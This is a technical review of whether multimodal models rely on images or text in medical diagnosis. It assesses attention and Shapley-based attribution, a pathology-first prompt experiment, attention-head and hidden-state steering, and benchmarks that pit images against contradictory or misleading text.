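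A bigger problem is that a token can receive high attention but have little influence. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, found that some image tokens, mostly in the background, receive a lot of attention whatever the question. Masking these "sink" tokens had little effect on performance, while masking the same number of random image tokens reduced it significantly. The model multiplies each token's value by its attention weight, and *VisiPruner* (2025) shows that sink tokens have unusually small values, so even a large weight adds little to the result. Text has sinks too, so *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025), which measures a clinical model's attention to images and text, sets the weight of the first token in the sequence to zero.

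Liu and colleagues found that the deeper layers of several models focused on the relevant part of a picture even when the answer was wrong. They conclude that the models perceive the evidence but fail to use it. Another possible explanation is that a model attends to the right patch of tissue but misreads it.

Since before multimodal models were common, researchers have disagreed about whether attention weights show how much each input matters to a model. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested older text models and found only a weak correlation between a word's attention weight and the effect of removing it. In one negative film review, they could shift the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the prediction. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, concluded, more mildly, that attention is a noisy guide to importance. Others replied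 that such results don't make attention useless as an explanation, and *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) summarises the dispute.

Some evidence from newer models supports using attention as a measure. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, compared two models and found that the share of attention going to the image followed the same trend as the Vision Ratio, which is how often a model's answer agrees with the image when the text contradicts it. With only two models, this is suggestive at best. Attention is a reasonable place to look for an explanation once another test has shown that an input matters, but it is weak evidence that the input matters.

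### Shapley values

Removing one input at a time gives confusing results when inputs work together. Suppose the model gives sarcoidosis a probability of 0.25 with neither the history nor the biopsy, 0.30 with the history alone, 0.35 with the biopsy alone and 0.60 with both. Removing only the biopsy lowers the probability by 0.30, and removing only the history lowers it by 0.25. The two drops add up to 0.55, although the two inputs together raised the probability by only 0.35.

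Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could have been added. The biopsy adds 0.10 if it comes before the history and 0.30 if it comes after, so its Shapley value is 0.20. The history's is 0.15, and the two now add up to 0.35. For *n* inputs, the value of input *j* is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{C \subseteq \{1,\dots,n\} \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{j\}) - v(C)\big]$$

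where $v(C)$ is the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set $C$.

Parcalabescu and Frank treat each text token and image patch as an input, then add up the absolute values for text and for images to get each one's share. In their tests of six older models, some relied more on text, one relied more on images and one was balanced. Taking absolute values removes the direction, as with S. The method also takes a lot of computation, because *p* tokens have 2^*p* possible combinations, or about a trillion for 40 tokens. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore sample only 2*p* + 1 combinations, or 81 for 40 tokens, which gives an approximate result.

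Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, reduce the number of combinations to four by treating the whole image as one input and the whole text as another. They report the joint effect separately. In the sarcoidosis example, the biopsy alone adds 0.10, the history alone adds 0.05, and having both adds another 0.20. They generate altered versions of the image and text that change the model's answer, rather than blanking out an input. Generating these takes 45 to 71 seconds per case.

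Hasić and colleagues applied this to 47 dermatology cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* with a commercial model, Qwen3.8 Omni Flash. The image accounted for 41.8% of the total effect in the cases with the shortest descriptions and 16.1% in those with the longest. A longer description may contain more useful evidence, so the drop doesn't show that the model relied too much on text.

The main objection to Shapley values is that they depend on how the model responds to inputs it would never normally receive, such as a history with random words masked next to a biopsy image with black squares in it. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that a model has learned little about such inputs, and that its erratic responses to them distort the result. Zhang, Ma and colleagues similarly object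 that tests which isolate one modality don't reflect how models handle both together.

Kumar and colleagues also show that the shares depend on how one divides up the inputs. If a biopsy and a CT scan can each raise the probability of a diagnosis by 0.30, and having both raises it no further, each gets a Shapley value of 0.15. If the examiner counts a duplicate of the CT scan as a third input, the biopsy's value falls to 0.10, although the model and the biopsy are unchanged. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) constructs cases in which an irrelevant input gets a higher value than a relevant one.

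### Measuring the effect of an instruction

The natural way to test a priority instruction is to measure the favoured input's influence with and without the instruction. Evidence Sensitivity can measure this influence, but accuracy can't. In the earlier example, a pathology-first prompt raised the probability of sarcoidosis equally in outcomes A and B, but the increase depended on the biopsy image only in A. If the other three diagnoses keep their relative proportions, S is 0.005 without the instruction, 0.048 in outcome A and 0.006 in outcome B.

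The same increase would be harmful if the biopsy were misleading, so S needs to be interpreted together with the change in the probability of the right diagnosis. S should also be measured for the other inputs. If it rises just as much for the CT scan and the history, the instruction has made the model more sensitive to its inputs in general, rather than giving priority to pathology.

The cross-modal gap is harder to interpret, because an instruction can narrow it by making the model respond less to written findings. An increase in RAPT would suggest that the words "pathology images" increased the model's attention to the image tokens, but it wouldn't show that those tokens changed the diagnosis. A researcher could use Shapley values to tell whether the instruction strengthened the biopsy's own contribution or its joint effect with the history, but would have to keep the instruction fixed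 while changing the evidence.

A model that reasons before answering may already have written "this is sarcoidosis" by the time it chooses a letter, and the probability of that letter will then be close to 1 whatever happened earlier. The researcher would instead have to run each case several times and use the proportion of runs that end in each diagnosis. Even a basic comparison, with and without the instruction and with and without the biopsy, takes four runs per case, or 1,592 runs for MEDSYN's English cases. Ten repetitions of each would bring the total to 15,920.

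## What happened when models were told to put pathology images first?

Chen and colleagues found that three small models usually responded less to a microscopy image than to an expert's written findings from it. They therefore rewrote the prompt to tell the models to put pathology images first, and ran MEDSYN's 398 English cases again. All three models chose the right diagnosis slightly more often, with Lingshu gaining six cases, Qwen2.5-VL three and HuatuoGPT-Vision one. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that closing the gap between how models respond to images and to text makes diagnosis more accurate. But the gains are small enough to be chance, and the new prompt changed several things at once.

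### The wording of the prompt

The new system prompt opens by telling the model that it is an expert clinician and should use all the information provided. The rest, most of it under the label "CRITICAL INSTRUCTION", has five parts:

- a command to "give PRIMARY WEIGHT" to pathology images when a case includes them
- a claim that these images are "the gold standard for diagnosis"
- a ranking that places them above "other imaging modalities"
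- an order to examine them carefully and base the diagnosis mainly on what they show
- a reminder in the user's message to examine and prioritise them

The ranking leaves out the patient's history, which is odd because Chen and colleagues had just argued that the history distracts models from better evidence. "Primary weight" implies that pathology outranks the history too, but the model has to infer this. Where laboratory results rank is also unclear, because a model might or might not count MEDSYN's pictures of them as "imaging".

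Several of these parts could change an answer without making the model rely more on the tissue. The claim about the gold standard might push the model towards diseases that doctors usually confirm by biopsy, such as cancer, whatever the slide shows. The instruction to look carefully might lead a model that explains its answer to describe the tissue before choosing. Repeating the phrase "pathology images" five times may also matter. One of the five is in the user's message, so the experiment tested more than a system prompt.

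Chen and colleagues compared the whole new prompt with their original one and did not test any part alone. Their appendix prints the new prompt but not the old one, so readers can't tell whether the opening lines about the expert clinician were also new. Testing each of the five parts separately would have taken 1,990 more answers per model, a modest amount of work for models of this size.

### Ten more right answers

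The table shows accuracy before and after the change, with the number of right answers in brackets. It also gives the microscopy NMSE, which measures how differently a model responds to an image and to the written findings from it.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Net gain | NMSE before | NMSE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 33.92% (135) | 34.67% (138) | 3 cases | 0.73 | 0.67 |
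| Lingshu | 36.93% (147) | 38.44% (153) | 6 cases | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 38.69% (154) | 38.94% (155) | 1 case | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Even with the new prompt, the best of the three models was 132 cases behind the two physicians.

Each model answered the same 398 questions under both prompts, so the right way to check for chance is a paired test. McNemar's test is the usual one for right-or-wrong answers. It sets aside the cases in which the model was right both times or wrong both times, because they don't distinguish between the prompts. Of the remaining cases, let *b* be the number that went from wrong to right and *c* the number that went from right to wrong. If the new prompt made no real difference, each of these changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. When *b* is larger than *c*, the exact two-sided p-value is

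$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

This is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, in either direction. Researchers conventionally treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

Chen and colleagues report only the net gain, *b* minus *c*, so readers can't calculate the actual p-values from the paper. But they can calculate the best case for the prompt, in which it changed no right answers to wrong ones, and see how quickly the result weakens if it changed some.

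| Model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-Vision | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 3 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Lingshu | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Lingshu | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| Lingshu | 20 | 14 | 0.39 |

So for two of the models, the gain could not be statistically significant, however many answers the prompt corrected and spoiled. Lingshu's gain could be significant only if the prompt corrected six answers and spoiled none, because a single spoiled answer would push the p-value above 0.05. These models get fewer than four in ten of the questions right, and many of their choices are probably close calls, so it would be surprising if a longer and more forceful prompt changed answers in only one direction.

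All three models improved, but that adds little evidence that the new wording helped. Even three unrelated models would all improve by chance about one time in eight. These three are closely related and answered the same questions, so all three could have gained from a few cases that happened to suit the new wording.

The benchmark is too small to detect an effect of this size, so these results don't rule one out. If the prompt raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and changed one answer in ten from right to wrong or wrong to right, a test would need about 3,500 cases to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. That is nearly nine times as many cases as MEDSYN's English set has.

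### Did the narrower gap produce the gains?

The microscopy NMSE fell in all three models, as did the share of cases in which the image influenced the model less than the text. Chen and colleagues write that the reduced gap "translates directly to downstream performance", and their evidence is that both figures improved together.

The model whose gap narrowed most did not gain the most accuracy, as one would expect it to if the narrower gap caused the gains. Lingshu had the largest gain in accuracy and the smallest change in NMSE, 0.02. Qwen2.5-VL's NMSE fell three times as far, but it gained half as many cases. The gains are small enough that this mismatch could be noise, so the results from these three models neither support nor refute the explanation.

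The two figures also describe different sets of cases. The microscopy NMSE covers only cases with a microscopy image, while the accuracy figures cover all 398. Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy separately for cases with and without pathology images, which would have been the most informative split available. The instruction applies only "when pathology images are provided", so the intended explanation would be much more plausible if Lingshu's six extra correct answers all came from cases with those images. If three of them came from cases without pathology images, the wording must have affected the answers in some other way.

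Chen and colleagues could also have checked whether the microscopy image gained influence in the cases that went from wrong to right, but they report only totals. They give no NMSE under the new prompt for CT, MRI or any other type of evidence, so the models may have become more responsive to images in general.

### Training on more microscopy

Chen and colleagues also tried to correct the same weakness by fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on selected examples. They made two sets of 3,000 examples each. One was a random sample from PubMedVision, a general collection of medical images with questions and answers. The other was half PubMedVision and half QUILT-LLaVA, a collection of microscopy examples from pathology videos. They trained Qwen2.5-VL for one pass through each set, with identical settings.

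Training on the general set raised accuracy from 33.92% to 34.67%, and training on the microscopy-heavy set raised it to 35.43%. Chen and colleagues point out that the second gain, 1.51 points, is double the first, 0.75. The second gain is six cases and the first is three. That three-case difference has a p-value of at least 0.25 by the same paired test.

Qwen2.5-VL reached the same score, 138 cases, after training on randomly chosen medical images as it did under the pathology-first prompt. So training that did not single out pathology did as well as the prompt on this test.

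Lingshu improved much more after training on the microscopy-heavy set. It scored 40.70%, a gain of 3.77 points, or 15 cases, compared with six cases from the prompt. This is the largest gain from any of Chen and colleagues' attempts to make a model use microscopy better, but they did not compare it with general training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the microscopy. The gain could also be due to chance, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. For example, if 40 became right and 25 became wrong, the p-value would be about 0.08.

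The two training sets differ in more than their share of microscopy. The microscopy examples come from a separate collection, whose style of question and answer may have helped or hurt the results. Chen and colleagues also don't report the microscopy NMSE after training, so they haven't shown that training narrowed the gap as intended. On these figures, fine-tuning is still the more promising approach, partly because, unlike prompting, it can change how the model processes an image. Deleting the patient's history gained Lingshu 28 cases without any training.

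### Missing controls

A new prompt changes the wording as well as the meaning, and wording alone can change a model's answers. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* measured this by asking eight models the same chest X-ray question in four equivalent forms. It reports agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when a model's answers always agree across the four forms and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. In the experiment that mixed images and histories, kappa ranged from 0.05 for Janus-Pro to 0.80 for Qwen2-VL. GPT-5 scored 0.75, and MedGemma 1.5, a medical model, scored 0.42.

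Qwen2-VL's high score is mildly reassuring, because all three of MEDSYN's models are built on its successor. But that test asked only whether an X-ray was normal or abnormal, and answers may change more easily when a model has to choose among four similar diagnoses. Even with a score of 0.80, some answers changed with the wording, and MEDSYN's largest gain was only six answers in 398.

Chen and colleagues could have added a control prompt, with an equally long and emphatic passage that either asked for careful work without mentioning pathology or gave primary weight to CT. If the CT version had also gained six cases, the extra words would be a better explanation than the priority given to pathology. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026), on skin diagnosis, uses this kind of control when it compares clinical descriptions in the prompt with generic text of the same length.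 Chen and colleagues used random text of matching length when they removed the patient's history, but not when they tested the new prompt.

They don't report repeated runs either. Repeated runs matter more if the models sampled their answers, because those answers may differ from one run to the next. A model that always picks the most probable letter will usually give the same answer again, so only rewording the prompt can show how fragile the result is. In *Prompt Configurations for Multimodal Large Language Models in Diagnosing and Staging Osteonecrosis*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran four models twice on hip scans and measured how well the two runs agreed on the stage of the disease. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the average was 0.51 when the models had a single image and 0.97 when they also had a radiologist's description of it.

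That study's "prompt configurations" are different sets of inputs: one image, an image with a description, or several images. Despite its title, it does not test a priority instruction, but it shows how unstable answers from images alone can be. MEDSYN's prompt experiment also supplied the diagnostic investigations as images.

Finally, Chen and colleagues tried the prompt on only three of the 18 models in their benchmark, all with about 7 billion parameters. They had a practical reason to measure the gap only in open models, because Evidence Sensitivity requires the probabilities behind each answer, which developers of commercial models often withhold. But they could have measured accuracy from the answers alone, and running the new prompt on Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have shown whether it helps a model that already gets more than 60% of the cases right. The prompt results also leave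 out the 54 Chinese cases, and Chen and colleagues tested the prompt on the same cases that inspired it.

### Other experiments with priority instructions

Chen and colleagues published the experiment in conference proceedings in July 2026, so there has been little time for replications, and none seems to have appeared. In the closest medical comparison, *The Cost of Context*, Jung and Wang (2026) gave models a chest X-ray along with written reports and told them to put the image first.

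Jung and Wang studied retrieval, in which software finds documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. For each X-ray, they supplied five reports, with the patient's own in the middle and the other four from similar cases. They ordinarily told the model to refer to the text when describing the image. In the alternative prompt, they told it that it "must prioritize the visual evidence in the X ray", that the text contained distractors from the past, and that it should ignore the text wherever it conflicted with the image. They scored the findings in each answer by F1, which penalises both missed findings and false ones, with 100 as a perfect score.

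| Model | X-ray only | With reports | With reports, image first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 63.76 | 66.33 | 65.38 |
| CheXagent-8B | 65.51 | 64.56 | 64.94 |

The instruction lowered MedGemma's score by 0.95 and raised CheXagent's by 0.38, moving both part of the way back towards their scores without reports. This is consistent with the models relying somewhat less on the text, which had been helping MedGemma and hurting CheXagent. The evidence is weak, however, because the standard deviations across repeated evaluations were between 0.7 and 0.8, about as large as the larger change.

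MedGemma's result also shows how such an instruction can do harm. One of the five reports described the X-ray the model was given, so a model that followed the instruction and ignored the text would have discarded its best evidence. The pathology-first prompt carries a similar risk whenever the tissue image is less informative than the rest of the case.

A small net change can hide many larger changes in individual answers, as Jung and Wang's other figures show. Among MedGemma's answers that were not already perfect, the improvements averaged 16.74 points, counting answers that didn't improve as zero. Since the overall average was 66.33, at least a third of the answers must have been imperfect, so the improvements alone would have raised the overall score by at least 5.6 points. The score fell by 0.95, so declines in other answers must have lowered it by at least 6.6 points. If MEDSYN's prompt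 changed answers to a similar degree, Lingshu's gain of six cases would be well within what chance could produce.

Jung and Wang compared the instruction with their own method, BAIR, which adjusts the model's attention directly. BAIR first runs the model without the reports and records how much attention the image receives and how concentrated that attention is. When the reports are present, it moves attention back towards those levels and reduces attention to text at the start and end of the documents. BAIR raised MedGemma's score to 68.31 and CheXagent's to 66.17, gains of 1.98 and 1.61 over the ordinary prompt. Adding the image-first instruction to BAIR lowered the scores to 65.69 and 65.58.

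The comparison somewhat favours BAIR, because Jung and Wang tuned its strength and reported only one image-first wording for the X-rays. BAIR also needs access to the model's internals, which users of commercial systems don't have. Still, the instruction did not improve on BAIR in either medical model, and in MedGemma it removed more than the whole gain.

Some prompts do change a model's behaviour a lot. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* introduces a "describe-then-decide" prompt, which asks the model to describe a skin image before diagnosing it. On 200 masked images, the model declined to answer 12% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 72% with this one. This is an improvement, because declining is the better response when there is nothing to diagnose. But the prompt adds a step and doesn't rank one input above another. The result is also weak evidence about accuracy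 on images that the model can see.

*ModaLens* comes closest to measuring whether a priority instruction increases an image's influence. It gives a 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma a chest X-ray, the radiologist's report and a yes-or-no question. It then replaces the X-ray with another, usually from a different examination of the same patient, and checks whether the answer changes. One version adds a sentence before the report, with a warning that the report may be wrong and may not describe this image, and an instruction to answer from the image.

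Across 3,199 cases, replacing the X-ray changed the model's preferred answer 1.22% of the time without the warning and 1.50% with it. The difference is about nine cases and could be chance. In the answers the model wrote, the rate rose from 0.84% to 1.38%, which is less likely to be chance but still tiny. Without the report, replacing the X-ray changed the preferred answer 18.26% of the time. The warning therefore restored less than 2% of the influence the image lost when the report was included.

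Removing the report made the model respond to the image, but on this set of questions its answers matched the findings recorded for the replacement X-ray no better than chance. A stronger warning might have changed more answers without making more of them right.

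## Do such instructions hold when image and text contradict each other?

A conflict test pairs an image with text that supports a different answer, so the model's answer shows which one it followed. A right answer in MEDSYN does not show this, because the history and the biopsy often support the same disease. In most conflict tests, a model told to follow the image does so more often, with increases ranging from a few percentage points to more than forty. Occasionally the instruction has the opposite effect. Most of the evidence comes from everyday photographs, which are much easier to read than a biopsy.

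### Zebras or wildebeests

Zhang and colleagues built the MC² benchmark to measure the Vision Ratio. It has 2,000 pairs of images and contradictory text, divided equally among eight kinds of question, including colours, counts and emotions. In one pair, the photograph shows zebras, the text describes two wildebeests in a dry savanna, and the model is asked to name the animal.

Language models wrote the contradicting texts. The researchers kept only pairs that two weak multimodal models could understand, and three annotators checked each one. Given only the photograph or only the text, the models in the study chose the matching answer more than 95% of the time. So if a model answers "wildebeests" when given both, it probably followed the text rather than failed to read the photograph. MEDSYN's tests could not distinguish between these two explanations.

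Each question offers two answers. Zhang and colleagues ask it twice, with the options in opposite order, and discard the result if the model changes its mind. They then calculate

$$\text{Vision Ratio} = \frac{S_{\text{vision}}}{S_{\text{vision}} + S_{\text{text}}}$$

where $S_{\text{vision}}$ and $S_{\text{text}}$ are the shares of questions on which the answer agrees with the photograph and with the text. The ratio measures which source a model follows. It doesn't measure whether following that source was wise.

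Without any instruction, most of the 20 open models followed the text. LLaVA-1.5, an older model, had a Vision Ratio of 13.4%, while the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, one of the models in MEDSYN's prompt test, reached 59.6%. Larger versions of a model followed the photograph more often. InternVL3's ratio rose from 41.2% at 9 billion parameters to 81.5% at 78 billion. The kind of question also mattered, as Qwen2.5-VL followed the photograph on 77.6% of questions about objects but only 18.0% of questions about emotions.

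Zhang and colleagues then told some of the models which source to use. The table shows Vision Ratios calculated from their results.

| Model | No instruction | Told to follow the image | Told to follow the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 (14B) | 55% | 95% | 31% |
| InternVL3 (9B) | 41% | 86% | 37% |
| CogVLM2 (19B) | 34% | 64% | 42% |
| GLM-4V (9B) | 37% | 60% | 39% |
| SPHINX-V2 | 25% | 32% | 28% |
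| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 16% | 36% | 25% |

The table omits Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision because their published results under the two opposite instructions share identical figures, which is probably a copying error.

The instruction to follow the image worked in every model, almost completely in the larger InternVL3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that instructions can guide a model's preference. But in four of the six models, as the last column shows, telling the model to follow the *text* also made it follow the image more. Qwen2-VL's ratio rose by 20 points under the image instruction and by 9 under the text instruction, so nearly half of the gain may have come from adding any sentence about the two sources, regardless of which it favoured. Perhaps such a sentence makes the model more responsive to the disagreement. Chen and colleagues' test of the pathology-first prompt had no control like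 the text instruction.

### Changing attention instead of the prompt

Pan and colleagues used MC² to compare their numerical control over attention with a one-sentence instruction at the end of the prompt: "Answer the question based on the image." The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the photograph. The last column gives the results when the researchers left out the text.

| Model | No instruction | Told to follow the image | 30 attention heads adjusted | Image alone |
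|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (8B) | 47.25% | 61.10% | 79.50% | 85.40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 32.70% | 48.75% | 59.80% | 84.35% |
| LLaVA-OneVision (7B) | 33.45% | 38.80% | 60.95% | 86.80% |
| InternVL3 (8B) | 30.10% | 41.90% | 51.70% | 82.50% |

The instruction added 5 to 16 points, and adjusting the heads added 22 to 32. Even with the instruction, LLaVA-OneVision gave the text's answer to about half of the questions.

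Qwen2.5-VL's initial preference differs between the two studies. Zhang and colleagues found that it followed the photograph on 52.2% of questions and the text on 35.4%. On the same benchmark, Pan and colleagues found that it followed the photograph on 32.70% and the text on 55.25%. One obvious difference is that Zhang and colleagues offered two options, while Pan and colleagues asked for a short answer in the model's own words. If that explains the reversal, a model's preference depends partly on the question format.

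To choose which heads to adjust, Pan and colleagues use activation patching, which means copying part of a model's internal calculation from one run into another. They first measure how far the model leans towards the image in a conflict:

$$\Delta = \log p(y_{\text{image}}) - \log p(y_{\text{text}})$$

Suppose the model gives "zebras" a probability of 0.2 and "wildebeests" 0.6. Then Δ is about −1.10, and the negative sign means the model favours the text. The researchers also run the model on the photograph alone and on the text alone, and record each attention head's output just before the answer. They then repeat the conflict run, replacing one head's output with its output from the photograph-only run. If the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.5, Δ rises by 0.59. Using the head's text-only output instead might change them to 0.15 and 0.65, which lowers Δ by 0.37.

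A head's score for this pair is the smaller of the two effects, here 0.37, or zero if either effect goes the wrong way. A high score therefore means that the head can push the answer in both directions. Pan and colleagues average the scores over only ten conflicting pairs and select the 30 highest-scoring heads out of more than a thousand.

Each selected head then gets a bias in favour of the trusted source:

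$$\tilde{a}_{ij} = a_{ij} + \alpha\,\hat{c}\,\big(\mathbb{1}[j \in F] - \mathbb{1}[j \in R]\big)$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the ordinary attention score of token *j* for token *i*, $F$ is the set of tokens from the favoured source, and $R$ is the set from the other source. The brackets equal 1 for tokens in $F$, −1 for tokens in $R$ and 0 for all others, such as those in the question. The number $\hat{c}$ is the head's score divided by the highest score of any head, and α sets the overall strength.

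Pan and colleagues set α to 30. In the earlier two-token example, a bias of 1 cut the history's weight from 0.27 to 0.05, and a bias of 30 would cut it to practically zero. Even a head with a tenth of the top score would give the history only about 0.1% of the weight. The rival source can still affect the answer through the heads that were not selected.

The effect depends on which heads are biased. Biasing 30 random heads in Qwen3-VL left image-consistent answers at 47.50%, almost the same as with no change. Biasing every head gave 77.10%, slightly less than the 79.50% from the selected 30. Those 30 also worked on three other conflict benchmarks without a new search. Across all four models and four benchmarks, the adjustment produced more image-consistent answers than the instruction did.

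The instruction was a rather weak baseline because it doesn't mention that the two sources may disagree, and Pan and colleagues tried no more forceful wording. The last column of the table shows a bigger problem for both methods, which is that deleting the text works better than either if someone already knows that the image is right and the text is wrong. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that deletion is a strong alternative, but argue that it discards useful information when the two sources agree. With text that agreed with the photograph, Qwen3-VL's accuracy rose from 85.40% to 94.50%.

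Zhang and colleagues steer the model in a different place. They run it once with an instruction to use the text and once with an instruction to use the image, and record its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the last token in a given layer. The average difference over many questions gives a direction:

$$u = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(x_i^{\text{text}} - x_i^{\text{image}}\big)$$

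Adding a scaled copy of *u* to the hidden states while the model answers pushes it towards the text, and subtracting it pushes the model towards the image. In Qwen2-VL, subtracting *u* raised image-consistent answers from 15.3% to 48.1%. The instruction alone achieved 32.3%, so it had moved the model in a useful direction, but not far enough.

Steering too strongly ruins the output. LLaVA-OneVision followed the image on 57.1% of questions at the standard strength but on 3.9% at double strength, because it had mostly stopped producing sensible language. The method also fails in LLaVA-1.5, which follows the original instructions too poorly to yield a usable steering direction. Like BAIR, both kinds of steering need access to the model's internals.

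### When the instruction backfires

In two of Pan and colleagues' tests, telling a model to follow the image clearly made it do so less often. On MMCD, a set of simple coloured shapes with contradictory captions, LLaVA-OneVision's share of image-consistent answers fell from 97.64% to 94.14%. The high starting rate left little room for improvement, but it doesn't explain the drop. The model also largely ignored the opposite instruction, still giving the image's answer 85.59% of the time when told to follow the caption.

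The second, more troubling failure is on PhD-icc, a set of questions about photographs with misleading descriptions, where the image's answer is the correct one. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 64.40% to 59.20% under the instruction. That is 52 fewer correct answers out of 1,000, a drop that would rarely happen by chance even if the instruction had changed 400 answers. Adjusting the heads raised accuracy to 70.20%.

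The wording of the misleading text may be the cause. In one example, a photograph shows a metal knife, and the text describes a ceramic knife "prominently featured in the image". A model told to answer "based on the image" could treat this description as information about the image. On a companion set, whose text doesn't claim to describe the photograph, the same instruction made almost no difference (69.50% and 69.90%). This explanation is speculative, and Zhang and colleagues found that an image instruction improved two other models on PhD-icc, raising LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 6.4% to 15.0%. If it is right, it would matter in medicine because radiology and pathology reports describe images. An instruction to rely on the biopsy image might need to specify whether the written report counts as part of it.

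### The order of the inputs

The position of each source in the prompt can change the result more than an instruction does. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models two passages that supported different wrong answers, one as ordinary text and the other as a picture of text, and then swapped the order. Eight of the 13 models switched which format they favoured on one set of questions, and six did on a second set.

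They also tested a system prompt that asked the model to consider the image and text together. The table shows their results on the first set, converted to Vision Ratios, where 50% means the model relied equally on both.

| Model | Picture first | Picture first, balancing prompt | Text first | Text first, balancing prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 16% | 41% | 87% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51% | 86% | 82% | 90% |

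Qwen2.5-VL mostly followed whichever source came last. The balancing prompt made it more balanced in both orders, but made GPT-5.4 more lopsided in both, even though GPT-5.4 had been almost perfectly balanced without the prompt when the image came first. Lee and colleagues saw similar instability when they told models to focus on one modality.

The effect of steering also depended on order. Steering Qwen2.5-VL towards the text with Zhang and colleagues' method reduced its Vision Ratio from 31% to 7% when the picture came first, but only from 89% to 80% when the text came first. Further training on conflicting examples reduced the imbalance in both orders, but by less than one percentage point when the picture came first.

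These pictures contain only printed words, so the results may not apply to photographs or images of tissue. If they do, placing the biopsy at the start of the input, to match its priority in a pathology-first prompt, could make a model like Qwen2.5-VL rely on it less. A fair test of the instruction would have to run each case in more than one order.

### Misleading text in medical tests

Few medical tests of such instructions exist, and the one with the most detailed results has no contradictory images. Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026) summarises a preprint by Jeong, Kim, Park and Lee, who gave ten open models 1,430 multiple-choice medical questions and 294 maths problems. In some versions, the user suggested a wrong answer, a faulty argument for it, or both. Telling the models to verify the reasoning first helped some, made no difference to others and made four of the ten worse. Yesil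 Science links the harm to limited reasoning ability, since a model that can't find the error may use the extra reasoning to justify it. The models adopted the user's wrong answer 78% of the time when it was a common mistake and 39% when it was less plausible.

A user's mistaken opinion isn't clinical evidence, so these results provide little direct evidence about images. But they show that a sensible-sounding warning can lower accuracy, and that its effect has to be checked in each model.

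*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), which involves medical images of unusual anatomy, describes a prompt that told GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick that the image probably showed atypical anatomy and gave the corresponding answer. The models were to answer differently only if the image provided "direct visual evidence", so the image was supposed to override the suggested answer. The prompt still reversed the performance gap between typical and atypical images, which means the suggested answer strongly affected the models despite the instruction to check it against the image. The prompt also can't serve as a remedy, because whoever writes it has to know the right answer for each atypical image in advance.

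*MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026), the closest medical equivalent of MC², uses 240 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, a radiologist confirmed the main finding and picked a plausible wrong one. The researchers then rewrote the reason for the scan, an earlier report or a preliminary note to suggest the wrong finding. Ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, chose among 12 labels.

The main measure, the switch-to-wrong rate, is how often a model gets an X-ray wrong once misleading material is added, counting only X-rays it labeled correctly from the image alone. The average rate was between 45.6% and 78.1%, depending on which text the researchers had altered. About three-quarters of these errors matched the finding that the text suggested. Misleading visual material, such as another patient's X-ray or an arrow pointing to the wrong place, also caused many errors, but only 17.6% of them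 matched the suggested finding, so it mostly disrupted the models rather than leading them to a particular wrong answer.

A prompt that warned a model about misleading text might prevent some of these switches, but it could do so by making the model ignore all text, including correct text. GPT-5.5 labelled 30.4% of the X-rays correctly from the image alone and 70.8% when it also had an accurate preliminary note, so a prompt that made it distrust every note would do far more harm than good. Training may work better than prompting. *Benchmarking and Mitigating the Impact of Noisy User Prompts in Medical VLMs* (2026) reports that medical models resisted misleading prompts considerably better after being trained to analyse the image and the prompt and then reflect on both before answering.

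### From photographs to patients

MC² works because the models can read its photographs. Models can rarely read medical images this well. The best of the ten models labelled only 35.8% of the chest X-rays correctly from the image alone, so a model told to trust the image would often rely on its own misreading.

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* gives a rough idea of how much accuracy falls when image and text contradict each other. GPT-5 had to decide whether chest X-rays were normal. It was right 83% of the time with the image and the patient's text, and 67% of the time with the image alone. When the text came from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 18%, an even deeper drop than Buckley and colleagues found with misleading vignettes.

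Suppose an instruction worked perfectly and made GPT-5 rely only on the image. Its accuracy would then be 67% whatever the text said. Without the instruction, if a fraction *q* of patients had misleading text, its accuracy would be

$$0.83(1 - q) + 0.18q = 0.83 - 0.65q$$

This falls below 0.67 only when *q* is more than about 0.25, so an instruction that the model obeyed perfectly would help only if more than about a quarter of patients had text that pointed to the wrong answer. A milder instruction that left some weight on the text could do better, but models score best on the conflict tests by following one source completely.

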